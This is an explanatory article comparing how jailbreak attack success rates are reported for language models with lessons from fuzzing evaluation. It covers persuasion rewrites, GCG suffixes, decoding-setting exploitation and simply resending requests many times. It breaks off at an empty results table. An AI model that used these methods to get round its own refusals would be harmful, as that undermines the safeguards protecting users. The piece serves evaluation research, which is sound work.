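# Reporting Jailbreak Attack Success Rates: Lessons from the Evaluation of Fuzzing

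## What does a jailbreak attack success rate measure, and how is it like a fuzzing result?

Developers train language models to refuse requests for help with crime, weapons or harassment. A jailbreak is a way of rewording or transforming such a request so that the model complies anyway. Researchers usually measure a jailbreak by its attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests in a test set that the attack gets the model to comply with. They compare these rates to argue that one attack is more effective than another, or that one model is safer than another. Software-security researchers similarly compare fuzzers, programs that feed other software huge numbers of partly random inputs until something crashes. They learned that a careless comparison can make the worse fuzzer look better, and they wrote rules for better comparisons.

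Two papers from early 2024 show the difficulty with jailbreaks. Both tested Llama 2 7B Chat, a small open model from Meta, with an attack that rewrites a harmful request in persuasive language. *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* (Zeng et al., 2024) introduced the attack and reported that it succeeded on 68% of the requests. On the same requests, it reported 16% for Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an attack that uses a model's internal gradients to search for text to append to the request. A month later, *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan et al., 2024) reported 2.7% for persuasion and 32.5% for GCG. The two papers ranked the attacks in opposite orders, even though the model and the names of the attacks were the same.

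### The parts of a jailbreak test

To tell which attack is stronger, a reader has to look at how each team built its test, and the two teams differed on almost every choice.

Zeng and colleagues used 50 requests from AdvBench, a widely used collection of harmful instructions, after removing near-duplicates. Mazeika and colleagues wrote 400 text requests, of which 100 ask for copyrighted text and another 100 come with supporting context. The mix of requests cannot explain the reversal by itself, because persuasion scored 0.7% and GCG 34.5% on the 200 requests that Mazeika and colleagues modeled on sets such as AdvBench.

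The attacks also differed, although they shared a name. Zeng and colleagues trained a rewriting model on 230 rewrites that had already succeeded, and used it with 40 persuasion techniques. That model was not public, so Mazeika and colleagues instead gave an ordinary model examples in its prompt and used only the five most effective techniques.

The target model is the language model together with its settings, of which sampling temperature matters most here. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution. Temperature controls how often it draws a token other than the most likely one. With greedy decoding, which Mazeika and colleagues used, the model always takes the most likely token, so repeating a prompt always produces the same response. At a higher temperature, a model may refuse a request once and comply the next time.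 Mazeika and colleagues found that another setting, response length, could change an attack success rate by up to 30% when the judge only searched for certain phrases. They considered comparisons across earlier papers "effectively meaningless" because those papers had not standardized response length.

An attempt is one response that the target model generates during an attack. Zeng and colleagues counted "trials" instead, each a pass through the 40 techniques that ended as soon as one worked. They reported a success rate of 68% with three trials, or up to 120 attempts, per request, and 92% with ten trials, or up to 400 attempts. Mazeika and colleagues ran the attack with five techniques and took one response to each prompt.

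A person, a rule or another model then judges whether a response counts as a success. Zeng and colleagues had GPT-4 score harmfulness from 1 to 5 and counted only a 5 as a success. Mazeika and colleagues trained a version of Llama 2 13B to label responses, and checked for copyrighted text by comparing responses with the originals.

The last step is aggregation, the rule that turns many labels into one percentage. Zeng and colleagues counted a request as broken if any attempt on it succeeded. Mazeika and colleagues defined the rate as the percentage of test cases, meaning individual attack prompts, that draw out the harmful behavior. If one of five rewrites of a request succeeds, the request adds a fifth of a success under this definition, but a whole success under Zeng and colleagues' rule. Fractional successes are how a set of 200 requests can yield a rate of 0.7%, which is equivalent to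 1.4 requests.

Later evidence makes it less likely that clashing rates generally come from one team getting its numbers wrong. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had AI agents rebuild 30 published attacks, then reran each one as closely as they could under the original paper's conditions. The new rates were on average 0.26 percentage points higher than the published ones, and the average absolute difference was 5.7 points. The largest differences were 16 points too low and 20 too high. The average slightly overstates the agreement, because the team gave an extra round of repairs only to attacks that came out more than ten points too low. Even so, the differences are small compared with the 65-point gap between 68% and 2.7%.

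The same project also shows that a paper can omit details that change an attack's success rate by many percentage points. For five of the attacks, Fang and colleagues compared versions that the agents built from the paper's text alone with versions built from the text and the official code. The average rate was 66.5% from text alone and 86.3% with the code, while the papers had reported an average of 77.0%. They chose some of these attacks for their large gaps, so the typical effect is probably smaller.

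A rerun by a third team also doesn't settle which of the two opening attacks is stronger. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tried both on Llama 2 7B with 50 AdvBench requests and three judges. GCG led by 34% to 26% when any response without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, and by 4% to 0% under a trained classifier. When a model scored how specific and convincing each answer was, persuasion led by 22% to 18%, which is 11 requests against 9. The attacks also had unequal budgets (limits on the attempts, computation, money or time an attack may use), and the team did not claim that the differences in success rate were statistically significant.

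### The formula

Most published rates follow the any-attempt rule, which Nguyen and colleagues write out. Take *n* requests and allow up to *K* attempts on each. Write *q*ᵢ for request number *i*, *y*ᵢₜ for the model's response on attempt *t*, and let the judge *J* return 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Then

$$
\mathrm{ASR}_K=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[\,J(q_i,y_{it})=1\ \text{for at least one}\ t\le K\,\big]
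$$

The bold **1** equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 when it is false, so the formula averages one yes-or-no result per request. An attack may stop early on a request once it succeeds, since further attempts cannot change that result. The average is called the one-shot rate, or ASR@1, when *K* is 1, and the best-of-*K* rate, or ASR@*K*, when *K* is larger.

The formula counts requests, though the name "attack success rate" doesn't make this clear. Suppose an attack makes ten attempts on each of 50 requests, and 20 of the 500 attempts succeed. If the successes fall on 20 different requests, the best-of-10 rate is 40%. If they all fall on the same two requests, it is 4%. The share of successful attempts is 4% in both cases. An attack that fails on nearly every attempt can therefore have a high rate if its few successes are spread across many requests.

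### Fuzzing

Miller and colleagues proposed fuzzing in 1990, according to *LLM-Fuzzer* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2024). To fuzz a program that converts image files, for example, a tester starts with a few ordinary images, called seeds. The fuzzer chooses one, mutates it, perhaps by flipping some bits, and runs the converter on the result. The simplest fuzzers observe only whether the program crashed. Others also record which branches of the code the input reached, and keep the mutated image for further mutation if it reached a new branch. The fuzzer repeats this loop, often for hours, until it reaches a goal or a timeout. Some fuzzers stop at the first crash, while others continue and collect as many different crashes as they can.

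Because the mutations are partly random, two runs of the same fuzzer on the same program can end quite differently. One total from each fuzzer is therefore not enough to show that a new fuzzer improves on an old one. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (Klees, Ruef and colleagues, 2018) examined 32 fuzzing evaluations and found problems in all of them. It says that a researcher making this comparison has to pick a baseline fuzzer, a sample of target programs, a measure of performance, and settings such as the seeds and the timeout. The researcher then has to run both fuzzers enough times for a statistical test to distinguish a real difference from luck. Fuzzing papers call each complete run a trial, but Zeng and colleagues use "trials" to mean something different.

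Most of these ingredients have a counterpart in a jailbreak test.

| Fuzzing evaluation | Jailbreak evaluation | Role in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Seed files | Starting prompts | Where the search begins |
| Timeout | Budget | How long the search may go on |
| Target programs | Target models and requests | The sample from which researchers generalize |
| Crash | Judged success | The event that researchers count |
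| Bug | Underlying weakness | The fault behind the event |

The top two rows match well. In the third, one item in fuzzing corresponds to two in jailbreaking, because a jailbreak researcher samples both models and requests, and a result may fail to generalize to other models or to other requests. The scoring also differs. A fuzzer can keep finding new bugs in one program, so its score has no fixed maximum, whereas an attack can't raise its score on a request once it has succeeded.

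The comparisons in the bottom two rows need more care. A crash is a fact about a program's behavior, but a response counts as a jailbreak success only if a judge labels it one, and judges make mistakes. Getting from events to faults is also harder for jailbreaks. Many crashing inputs can trigger the same bug, and programmers can check this by fixing the bug and running the inputs again. A language model has no faulty line to fix, so there is no equally clean way to tell whether a hundred successful prompts exploit one weakness or a hundred.

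Some jailbreak attacks, such as GPTFuzzer and LLM-Fuzzer, are fuzzers that mutate prompt templates and keep the ones that work. But using fuzzing to attack a model is different from borrowing researchers' rules for evaluating fuzzers.

### Estimates, estimands and threat models

The fuzzing rules cover how to run a fair comparison once a researcher knows what to compare. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, a position paper that draws on statistics and the social sciences, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) address the earlier question of when it makes sense to compare two success rates at all.

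They start from a distinction that statisticians make between an estimate and an estimand. The estimate is the number that comes out of the experiment. The estimand is the underlying quantity that the number is supposed to reveal. In a jailbreak test, the estimand is the probability that the attack succeeds on a request from the whole population of requests that the researcher cares about. To pin it down, the researcher has to state a threat model, which has three components:

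- a success criterion *s*, meaning the true standard for a harmful response, such as an expert's ruling on whether it breaks a stated policy;
- a distribution of goals *D*, meaning the kinds of harmful request at issue and how often each occurs;
- the conditions, meaning the attacker's access, information and resources, including the number of attempts.

For an attacker with *K* attempts, who needs only one to work, the estimand is

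$$
\alpha_K=\Pr_{q\sim D}\big[\,s(q,y_t)=1\ \text{for at least one}\ t\le K\,\big]
$$

This has the same form as the formula for the rate, except that the experiment uses a finite list of requests instead of the distribution *D* and a fallible judge *J* instead of the true standard *s*.

Two conditions together make a comparison meaningful. One, which Chouldechova and colleagues call conceptual coherence, is that the two estimands must be quantities that it makes sense to compare. They give the example of an imaginary medical trial in which 65% of patients survive on a new treatment and 40% on the standard one. If both figures are three-year survival rates, they at least measure the same thing. If the new treatment's figure covers two years and the standard treatment's covers three, they do not, because patients on the standard treatment had an extra year in which to die. Enrolling more patients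 would make the estimates more precise but would not fix this problem. Chouldechova and colleagues find the same kind of mismatch in well-known jailbreak papers, including one that compared a best-of-392 rate for its own attack with a one-shot rate for GCG.

Researchers can do this without changing the attack, because one experiment can support several estimands. *NeuronFuzz* (2026), which presents another fuzzing attack, defines three success rates: the share of questions for which the search finds any working template, the share that a single template breaks, and the share that at least one of a small set of templates breaks. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) finds gaps of 18 to 33 percentage points between the best single configuration of an attack and the combined reach of all its configurations. The budget is also part of the estimand, and *Fair ASR* (2026)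 reports that changing it can reverse the ranking of attacks. Even the same label can refer to different estimands. Depending on the paper, "Top-1" can mean that any one of many attempts succeeded, or it can mean the score of the single best template.

The other condition is measurement validity, which means that each rate must soundly measure its own estimand, even when the two estimands match. The listed requests may misrepresent the population, or the judge may depart from the true standard, possibly by different amounts for different models or attacks. The standard itself can also be poor. For example, Chouldechova and colleagues imagine defining a harmful response as one that contains the word "hibiscus". A judge could apply that rule without error, but the resulting rate would not measure safety.

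Standardizing the requests, settings and judge, as HarmBench attempted to do, removes many accidental differences, but Chouldechova and colleagues argue that this is not enough. An intelligence test in English does not measure the same thing in a child who speaks no English as in one who does. Similarly, a shared judge may not measure the same thing in two models if it misclassifies one model's style of response more often than the other's. Standardization can also leave out conditions that define the estimand. Fang and colleagues tested all 30 of their rebuilt attacks with one set of requests and one judge, but ran each attack with its own default settings. Some of those attacks send a single prompt and others make repeated attempts, so the table of results mixes different estimands.

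The two opening results could both be accurate because they estimate different things. The 68% figure estimates how often an attacker with a trained rewriter succeeds at least once on a request in up to 120 tries. The 2.7% figure estimates how often a single prompt from a weaker rewriter works on a model with no randomness in its responses. Readers who ask which attack is stronger usually want to know how persuasion would compare with GCG if the two had equal resources, and neither figure measures that.

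Red teams, the people who attack a system to find its faults, often want only to show that a failure is possible. One verified example is enough for that, however many attempts it took, and a developer can act on it without knowing a success rate. The framework does not apply to this use of jailbreak testing. The two conditions apply when someone turns a collection of such examples into a percentage and compares it with another.

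## What did researchers find wrong with fuzzing evaluations?

The problems that Klees and colleagues found in 32 fuzzing papers did not prove the papers' conclusions wrong. To find out whether the flaws mattered, the team ran its own comparison of two fuzzers, AFL and AFLFast, using more than 50,000 hours of processor time. AFL had been a baseline in 14 of the 32 papers. AFLFast is a modified version of AFL that devotes more of its testing to parts of a program that few inputs reach, and its developers had reported that it found more crashes than AFL.

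The team ran both fuzzers on five programs. Three of them (nm, objdump and cxxfilt) help programmers inspect compiled code, and AFLFast's developers had used them in their tests. The other two, gif2png and FFmpeg, process images and video. Each run lasted 24 hours, and the team generally ran each fuzzer at least 30 times in each condition.

### Runs, timeouts, seeds and programs

On nm, AFL found a median of 448 crashing inputs over 30 runs, and AFLFast found a median of 1,239. But one run of AFL found just over 1,200, while one run of AFLFast found about 800. A researcher who compared only those two runs would have called AFL the better fuzzer. Seventeen of the 32 papers did not report the number of runs, and Klees and colleagues inferred from context that it was one. Of the 15 papers that reported several runs, 12 gave no indication of how much the results varied.

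Even a median over many runs can mislead. In thirty 24-hour runs of each fuzzer on gif2png, AFLFast's median was 51 crashes and AFL's was 39, but the difference was not statistically significant, so luck could plausibly explain it.

The ranking also depended on how long the fuzzers ran. In one experiment, the team started both fuzzers on nm from three sample files. After six hours, AFLFast led by a median of four crashes to none, but after 24 hours, AFL led by 14 to 8. (The paper's introduction swaps the two fuzzers, but its data show AFLFast ahead first.) Both differences were statistically significant, so more six-hour runs would only have made a researcher more confident in a ranking that later reversed. Eleven of the 32 papers had used timeouts of roughly six hours or less.

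Changing the seed could erase a fuzzer's advantage. AFLFast's large lead on nm came from runs that started with an empty file. With a small valid file instead, the medians fell to 24 crashes for AFLFast and 23 for AFL. On FFmpeg, the team also tested a version of AFL without coverage tracking, which mutated files with no information about which code they reached. Starting from an empty file, this version found no crashes, while normal AFL found a median of 382.5. Starting from a single generated video, the version without tracking found 5,000 crashes and normal AFL found 102. Yet 19 of the 32 papers left out details of the seeds.

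Results also depended on which programs were tested. When fuzzing started from an empty file, AFLFast was significantly better than AFL on the three programs from its developers' own tests, but not on gif2png or FFmpeg. The median paper in the survey tested seven real programs, and papers usually didn't explain why their choices were representative. Few papers shared any programs, and those that did often used different versions.

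### Crashes and bugs

All of these comparisons counted crashes that AFL labels "unique". AFL gives a crash this label if the input took a branch that no earlier crashing input had taken, or skipped a branch that all the earlier ones had taken. One bug can therefore produce many "unique" crashes if inputs can reach it by many routes.

Klees and colleagues measured how far this inflates the count on cxxfilt. Programmers had fixed most of the program's bugs since the version under test, so the team built 812 later versions and ran 57,142 crashing inputs on each. If an input stopped crashing the program at a particular version, they attributed the crash to the bug fixed in that version. They also inspected the fixes by hand and split up one batch of changes that had fixed several bugs. They traced all but about a hundred of the inputs to nine bug fixes.

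Counting bugs instead of unique crashes also changed the comparison between AFLFast and AFL. AFLFast found far more unique crashes, and the difference was almost certainly not due to chance. But it found only slightly more bugs per run, and that difference narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.066, against the usual threshold of 0.05).

Another popular method, stack hashing, groups crashes by the last few function calls before the failure. It did better, but still split the crashes from nine bugs into 595 groups. It could also hide bugs, because about 16% of the groups mixed crashes from different bugs. One of the nine bugs had only two crashing inputs, and both fell into groups with crashes from other bugs, so a researcher who kept one crash per group could have missed it.

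This finding complicates the team's earlier results. They acknowledged that the variation between runs, seeds and timeouts might have been smaller if they had counted bugs throughout. But they argued that smaller differences would make repeated runs more necessary, since it takes more data to tell a small advantage from luck. They also had ground truth (independently established facts, here the bug fixes) for only one program, so the amount of overcounting could be quite different in others.

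Their recommendations were:

- do many runs of each fuzzer, and compare them with a statistical test;
- use a range of target programs with known bugs;
- measure performance by known bugs found, with code coverage (how much of the program's code the inputs execute) as a secondary measure;
- try several well-documented sets of seeds, including an empty file;
- run for at least 24 hours or justify a shorter time, and plot performance over time.

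### Did practice improve?

Following this advice takes a lot of computing power, and Klees and colleagues had based it on only five programs. In *My Fuzzer Beats Them All!* (2021), Paaßen, Surminski and colleagues tested whether researchers could safely do less. Their 616 experiments took 284,000 hours of processor time and used 42 programs that each contained one known bug. They compared AFL with four of its variants and three fuzzers derived from it (AFLFast, FairFuzz and AFL++).

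AFL, FairFuzz and AFL++ all clearly beat AFLFast when each fuzzer was run 10 times, but with 30 runs AFLFast did about as well as AFL and FairFuzz, and AFL++ was ahead of all three. Rankings also changed with running time and with the choice of programs, even when the team picked 35 of the 42 programs at random. The team concluded that runs on their programs should last at least eight hours, and that researchers short of computing power should shorten the runs before reducing their number.

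Their results on seeds differed from the earlier ones. On most programs, the fuzzers did as well or better when they started from sample files than from an empty file. In the earlier tests, AFL and AFLFast found far more crashes in nm and FFmpeg when they started from an empty file. The two teams used different programs, and one timed how long it took to find a known bug while the other counted crashes. Neither result shows which kind of seed is better in general, which is a reason to test both.

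*SoK* (Schloegel, Bars and colleagues, 2024) is the fullest record of whether researchers followed the advice. The team identified 289 fuzzing papers from seven leading security and software-engineering conferences between 2018 and 2023, and closely read a random 150. Of these, 63% used no statistical test and 73% gave no measure of uncertainty, such as a range around the average. More than half used fewer than ten runs in at least one experiment. Of the 150 papers, 15% used the Mann-Whitney U test, as Klees and colleagues had, but with too little data (five runs or fewer). With three runs per fuzzer, this test cannot reach significance at the 5% level, even if every run of one fuzzer beats every run of the other.

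Evaluations had still improved. None of the 32 papers in the 2018 survey compared fuzzers with a statistical test, while 37% of the later papers did. The share that did not report the number of runs fell from 53% to 14%. These comparisons are rough because the two teams selected papers differently. Of the later papers, 56% included at least one 24-hour experiment, so researchers seem to have adopted the advice on timeouts more readily than the advice on statistics. Half of the later papers still did not disclose their seeds, and 5% gave one fuzzer more computing resources than another.

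Schloegel and colleagues also checked a popular way of showing that a fuzzer is useful in practice, which is to list the CVEs it has produced. A CVE is an entry in a public catalogue of security vulnerabilities. The team looked up 339 CVEs from 35 papers, with these results:

| Status | CVEs | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fixed or acknowledged by developers | 145 | 43% |
| Details not yet public | 88 | 26% |
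| Ignored by developers | 69 | 20% |
| Invalid, for example a duplicate or not a bug | 37 | 11% |

The 43% figure is a lower bound, because some of the unpublished entries may be valid. Of the 251 entries the team could examine, 58% were valid. About half the papers (18 of 35) listed only CVEs that developers had fixed. Some of the ignored reports concerned projects that developers had abandoned years earlier, and others described minor faults, such as memory leaks in programs that run only briefly. One maintainer called such reports "fuzzer fake CVEs". A count of CVEs therefore depends partly on which software a researcher chose and how many entries they requested.

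### Attempts to reproduce published results

Schloegel and colleagues then re-examined eight papers, rerunning experiments where possible, and could not fully confirm the claims of any of them. They had chosen papers whose evaluations caught their attention during the survey, so the eight cases are more useful as examples of how an evaluation can go wrong than as an estimate of how many fuzzing results are wrong.

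Sometimes the new fuzzer's advantage shrank. FishFuzz's developers had measured coverage on a copy of each program that contained extra checking code, which only FishFuzz was set up to explore. Measured this way, FishFuzz led AFL++ by 8.44% on cxxfilt, but the lead was 1.69% on a standard copy.

DARWIN, another fuzzer, uses an evolutionary algorithm to choose its mutations. Its developers reported that it had the highest median coverage on 15 of 19 programs, but Schloegel and colleagues found that it did on 4 of 18. They also replaced the evolutionary algorithm with random choices and saw no statistically significant difference. Any advantage DARWIN had over older fuzzers might therefore have come from another change in its code.

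For other fuzzers, the ranking reversed. FuzzJIT's developers reported that it covered 16% to 33% more code in three JavaScript engines than the rival fuzzer Fuzzilli, but in the rerun it covered 2% to 12% less. Schloegel and colleagues suspected that the original comparison had used an outdated version of Fuzzilli. MemLock, which looks for bugs that exhaust a program's memory, produced many more "unique" crashes than AFL on three programs, but it found three bugs and AFL found four. MemLock's developers had also lowered a memory limit when testing a program called flex, without saying so in the paper. The crashes they reported did not occur at the normal limit.

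Missing materials made some claims hard to check. For one program, PolyFuzz's published files included 58 seeds for PolyFuzz and 39 for a competing fuzzer, and the PolyFuzz seeds covered over three times as much code before fuzzing began. Its developers said they had given all the fuzzers the same seeds in the actual experiments, but they had not kept those seeds. Firm-AFL's published code did not compile. SoFi's release lacked crucial parts. Browser developers had also rejected all seven vulnerabilities that the SoFi paper claimed in current browser engines, six of them before the paper's submission deadline.

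Schloegel and colleagues recommended at least ten runs, equal access to seeds, and baselines that switch off one new component at a time, so readers can see which components help. They also advised reviewers not to require CVEs as evidence of practical impact.

### Shared benchmarks

Klees and colleagues had called for a common set of test programs, and two well-known ones appeared in 2020. Google announced one of them, *FuzzBench* (2020), as a free service for evaluating fuzzers, explaining that it was hard to know how well new tools would perform across many real programs. FuzzBench runs each fuzzer several times on fixed versions of real programs, with the same seeds and computing resources, and produces a statistical report. It originally measured code coverage. Metzman, Szekeres and colleagues (2021) wrote that FuzzBench was on its way to becoming a standard platform.

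The other benchmark, Magma, measures bugs directly. Its developers take bugs that programmers have already fixed, put them back into newer versions of the same programs, and add checks that signal when an input triggers one. The latest version has 138 bugs in nine programs, according to Madadi, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *In Bugs We Trust?*

Researchers adopted FuzzBench and Magma slowly. In Schloegel and colleagues' sample, 10% of papers used FuzzBench and 4% used Magma, although some of the papers were older than either benchmark. More papers (17%) used LAVA-M, an older set of programs with artificial bugs that are unrealistically easy for fuzzers to find. Another 61% used no benchmark.

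Developers can also tune their fuzzers to a shared benchmark. *Fuzzing* (2022) reports concerns that AFL++ had been tuned to FuzzBench. It also shows that a fuzzer's rank depends on properties of the benchmark. For example, AFL tended to rank higher when the seeds already covered more of the program. The paper suggests that researchers should report both the ranking and the conditions under which it changes.

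Klees and colleagues had suggested competitions on unfamiliar programs as a defense against tuning. *SBFT Tool Competition 2023* describes a competition that used FuzzBench to measure coverage on 38 benchmark programs. On libjpeg, every fuzzer's score was within 2% of the best, while on another program the best fuzzer covered about twice as much code as the worst. On a benchmark made up of programs like libjpeg, all fuzzers would look about equally good.

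Newer evaluations show what it costs to follow the guidelines. *FirmReBugger* (2026) compares nine fuzzers for firmware, the software built into devices, using known bugs and ten 24-hour runs per program. This took ten years of processor time. Its authors report the number of bugs that a fuzzer found at least once in ten runs, along with a measure of consistency. Write *B* for the set of bugs, *T* for the number of runs, and *c*<sub>b</sub> for the number of runs in which the fuzzer found bug *b*. Then

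$$
\mathrm{Consistency}=\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b\in B}\frac{c_b}{T}
$$

If there are four bugs and a fuzzer finds each in just one of ten runs, a different run for each bug, it scores 100% for bugs found but only 10% for consistency. A jailbreak's best-of-10 rate differs from its share of successful attempts in the same way.

*SoK* (2026), a survey of fuzzing for hardware designs, describes the same kind of fragmented evaluation that software fuzzing had and proposes FuzzBench as a model. But it recommends separate benchmarks for different testing goals, because a single leaderboard would mix results that can't be compared.

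### Can code coverage stand in for bugs?

FuzzBench and Magma reflect a long-running disagreement about whether to measure code coverage or count bugs. Supporters of coverage argue that a fuzzer cannot find a bug in code it never runs. Researchers can also measure coverage in every program, even one where no fuzzer finds a bug. Critics respond that running a faulty line often doesn't trigger the fault, which may also require a particular value. Some fuzzers also deliberately concentrate on a few suspicious places. Klees and colleagues gave the example of AFLGo, which could be underrated if researchers measured its coverage of the whole program.

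Early evidence seemed to support the critics. *UNIFUZZ* (2020) reports correlations between line coverage and the number of unique bugs that fuzzers found, most of them below 0.60 on a scale from −1 to 1. On one network tool, for instance, the fuzzer with the highest coverage did not find the most bugs. But Paaßen and colleagues pointed out that UNIFUZZ identifies unique bugs by the last three function calls before a crash. This is a form of stack hashing, so errors in the bug counts could partly explain the weak correlations.

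Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman (2022) counted bugs more carefully in *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking*. They ran ten fuzzers on 24 programs, with 20 runs of 23 hours for each combination. Software grouped the resulting 341,595 bug reports into 409 apparent bugs, which two engineers reduced by hand to 235. As fuzzers covered more code, they found more bugs, and the correlation was very strong.

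Someone choosing a fuzzer needs to know something different, namely whether the one with the most coverage also finds the most bugs. To answer this, Böhme and colleagues ranked the fuzzers on each program by both measures and compared the rankings, using Spearman's rank correlation. For *m* fuzzers without ties, where *d*ᵢ is the difference between fuzzer *i*'s two ranks, the formula is

$$
\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_{i=1}^{m}d_i^2}{m(m^2-1)}
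$$

The value ranges from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. If two rankings of three fuzzers differ only in the order of the top two, it is 0.5. Böhme and colleagues found a value of 0.38 after one hour and 0.49 after 23 hours. With ten fuzzers and no ties, 0.49 means a fuzzer's two ranks typically differ by about three places. Even among pairs of fuzzers with statistically significant differences on both measures, the fuzzer that did better on coverage did worse at finding bugs on 10% to 15% of programs. They recommended reporting both measures.

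Evidence from everyday use is harder to interpret. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2025) studied about 1.12 million sessions of OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for fuzzing open-source software as it changes. Coverage rose in 51.6% of the sessions that found a bug and 20.6% of those that did not, but it also fell more often in sessions that found bugs (27.9% against 18.4%). Shirai and colleagues think that large code changes probably caused these falls. New code can contain new bugs as well as alter coverage, so the association does not show that raising coverage helps find more bugs. The study also did not compare different fuzzers.

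The most recent part of the dispute is about whether bug counts are reliable. Madadi and colleagues, who include Böhme, suspected that the modest agreement in the 2022 study came partly from noise in the ranking by bugs. Bugs are rare, so a fuzzer's rank may depend heavily on which programs are in the benchmark. To test this, they borrowed a method that psychologists use to check whether the questions in a survey measure the same thing. They split the benchmark programs at random into two halves, ranked the fuzzers on each half, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. They repeated this for many splits and averaged the results.

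Rankings by coverage agreed strongly between the two halves on both FuzzBench and Magma. Rankings by bugs agreed only weakly on FuzzBench and moderately on Magma. The team then tried to predict the bug ranking on one half from results on the other. Coverage was a better predictor than the number of bugs on FuzzBench, but the two were about equally good on Magma, which was built for counting bugs.

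These results weaken the case for treating bug counts as the deciding measure, at least on benchmarks where bugs are scarce. They do not show that coverage can replace bug counts in every comparison. A measure can rank fuzzers very consistently and still consistently underrate one kind, such as those that concentrate on a few suspicious places. The results are averages over eight or nine fuzzers, so they might not reveal such a case.

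In *Evaluating Feedback-Driven Black-Box Processes via Stochastic Modeling and Simulation*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose replacing coverage and bug counts, which they describe as ad hoc and sensitive to randomness. Their alternative is a statistical model based on the share of a fuzzer's inputs that trigger any bug. They consider a run long enough when this share is close to the value it would reach if the fuzzer ran forever, which gives researchers a principled alternative to a fixed 24 hours. But the share is the same whether a thousand inputs trigger one bug or many different bugs, so it cannot by itself solve the problem that Klees and colleagues found in cxxfilt.

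## How does the number of attempts change the success rate?

A short calculation shows how quickly extra attempts can raise a best-of-*K* rate. Suppose each attempt on a request succeeds with probability *p*, whatever happened on earlier attempts. One attempt then fails with probability 1 − *p*, and all *K* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*K*</sup>. The probability of at least one success is

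$$
P_K=1-(1-p)^K
$$

If *p*, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 1%, the chance of at least one success is about 60% within 90 attempts, as Nguyen and colleagues calculate, and 98% within 392. The chance that any single attempt succeeds stays at 1% throughout.

A test set contains many requests, and some are easier to break than others. If request number *i* has success probability *p*ᵢ, the expected best-of-*K* rate over *n* requests is

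$$
\mathrm{ASR}_K=1-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)^K
$$

The success rate over repeated attempts depends on how the probabilities are spread across requests as well as on their average. Suppose an attack has a one-shot success rate of 10% on each of two models. On the first model, every request has a 10% chance of success at each attempt, so the best-of-20 rate is 88%. On the second, a tenth of the requests succeed every time and the rest never do, so the best-of-20 rate is still 10%. The two models would look equally safe in a one-shot test, but an attacker with 20 attempts per request could break almost nine times as many requests on the first.

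These examples are the two extremes. For a given one-shot rate, the best-of-*K* rate is highest when all requests are equally easy to break, and lowest when each request breaks either always or never. Real test sets fall in between, so converting a one-shot rate into a best-of-*K* rate requires knowing more about the individual requests.

### Generation Exploitation against GCG

Chouldechova and colleagues criticized a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues for comparing a best-of-392 rate with a one-shot rate. The paper introduced Generation Exploitation, an attack that leaves the request unchanged and varies how the target model chooses its words. Huang and colleagues used 49 decoding settings, which differed in temperature or in how many of the most likely tokens the model could choose from. They sampled eight responses under each setting, or 392 per request. A scoring model picked the most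 promising response, and a judge then decided whether it was a success.

The paper that introduced Generation Exploitation reported a success rate of 89% for its attack and 31% for GCG on Llama 2 13B Chat, and concluded that its attack was more effective. But the GCG figure was based on only one response per request. GCG's search ran for 500 steps and produced 500 suffixes (not all different), and only the last one was tested.

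The difference in the number of attempts could account for a gap of this size. A request with a 1% chance of success on each attempt would have a 98% chance of counting as broken under the best-of-392 rule and a 1% chance under the one-shot rule. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would take 392 of the 500 GCG suffixes and count a request as broken if any of them worked. The published figures don't show which attack would do better on that test.

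Chouldechova and colleagues also tested whether the decoding settings mattered. Huang and colleagues had claimed that some settings make models more vulnerable, but trying many settings also means making many attempts. To separate the two effects, Chouldechova and colleagues used the same 100 requests and sampled 49 responses under each of 49 settings from the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 Chat. This let them compare one attempt with 49 while holding the setting fixed.

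The one-shot rate stayed near 20% under almost every setting and changed only at the highest temperatures. The best-of-49 rate, however, rose as the temperature increased and as the model could choose from more tokens. At higher temperatures, many requests became less likely to succeed on a given attempt, but others went from almost no chance of success to a small one. These changes roughly cancelled out in the one-shot average, but the best-of-49 rate still rose because a small chance on each attempt becomes a much larger chance over 49 attempts.

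A made-up example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that at a low temperature, 20 of 100 requests always succeed and 80 never do. At a higher temperature, those 20 requests succeed 80% of the time and the other 80 succeed 5% of the time. The one-shot rate is 20% at both temperatures, but the best-of-49 rate is 20% at the low temperature and about 94% at the higher one.

### Does an attack beat asking again?

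If repetition alone can raise a success rate this much, a best-of-*K* rate for an attack needs a baseline with the same number of attempts. The simplest baseline is to send the original request *K* times, but many papers send it only once. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a large study by Chu and colleagues that compared 17 attacks on eight models. The study used about 50 attempts per request for the attacks but measured the success of unmodified requests with a single response.

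Chouldechova and colleagues reran this baseline on Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the safest models in the study. They sent each of the 160 unmodified requests 50 times at a temperature of 2.0, and 83% succeeded at least once. Chu and colleagues had reported 31% with one response per request. Their strongest attack on this model reached 88%, and most of their other attacks stayed below 60%.

The two teams used different judges, so the difference between 83% and 88% isn't a reliable measure of what the strongest attack adds. Some of the requests were mild enough that answering them would break no reasonable policy, which makes a high baseline easier to reach. The temperature of 2.0 is also unusually high. Still, the result shows that a rate of 60% after 50 attempts is weak evidence that an attack's rewording helped.

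In October 2026, Nguyen and colleagues published a similar test at a more ordinary temperature of 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running open models. They sent each of 50 unchanged AdvBench requests to Llama 2 7B 100 times and used the same three judges as in their comparison of persuasion and GCG. They had also tested each request with a single response and run eight attacks on the same model.

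| Judge | Unchanged, 1 attempt | Unchanged, 100 attempts | Best of eight attacks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
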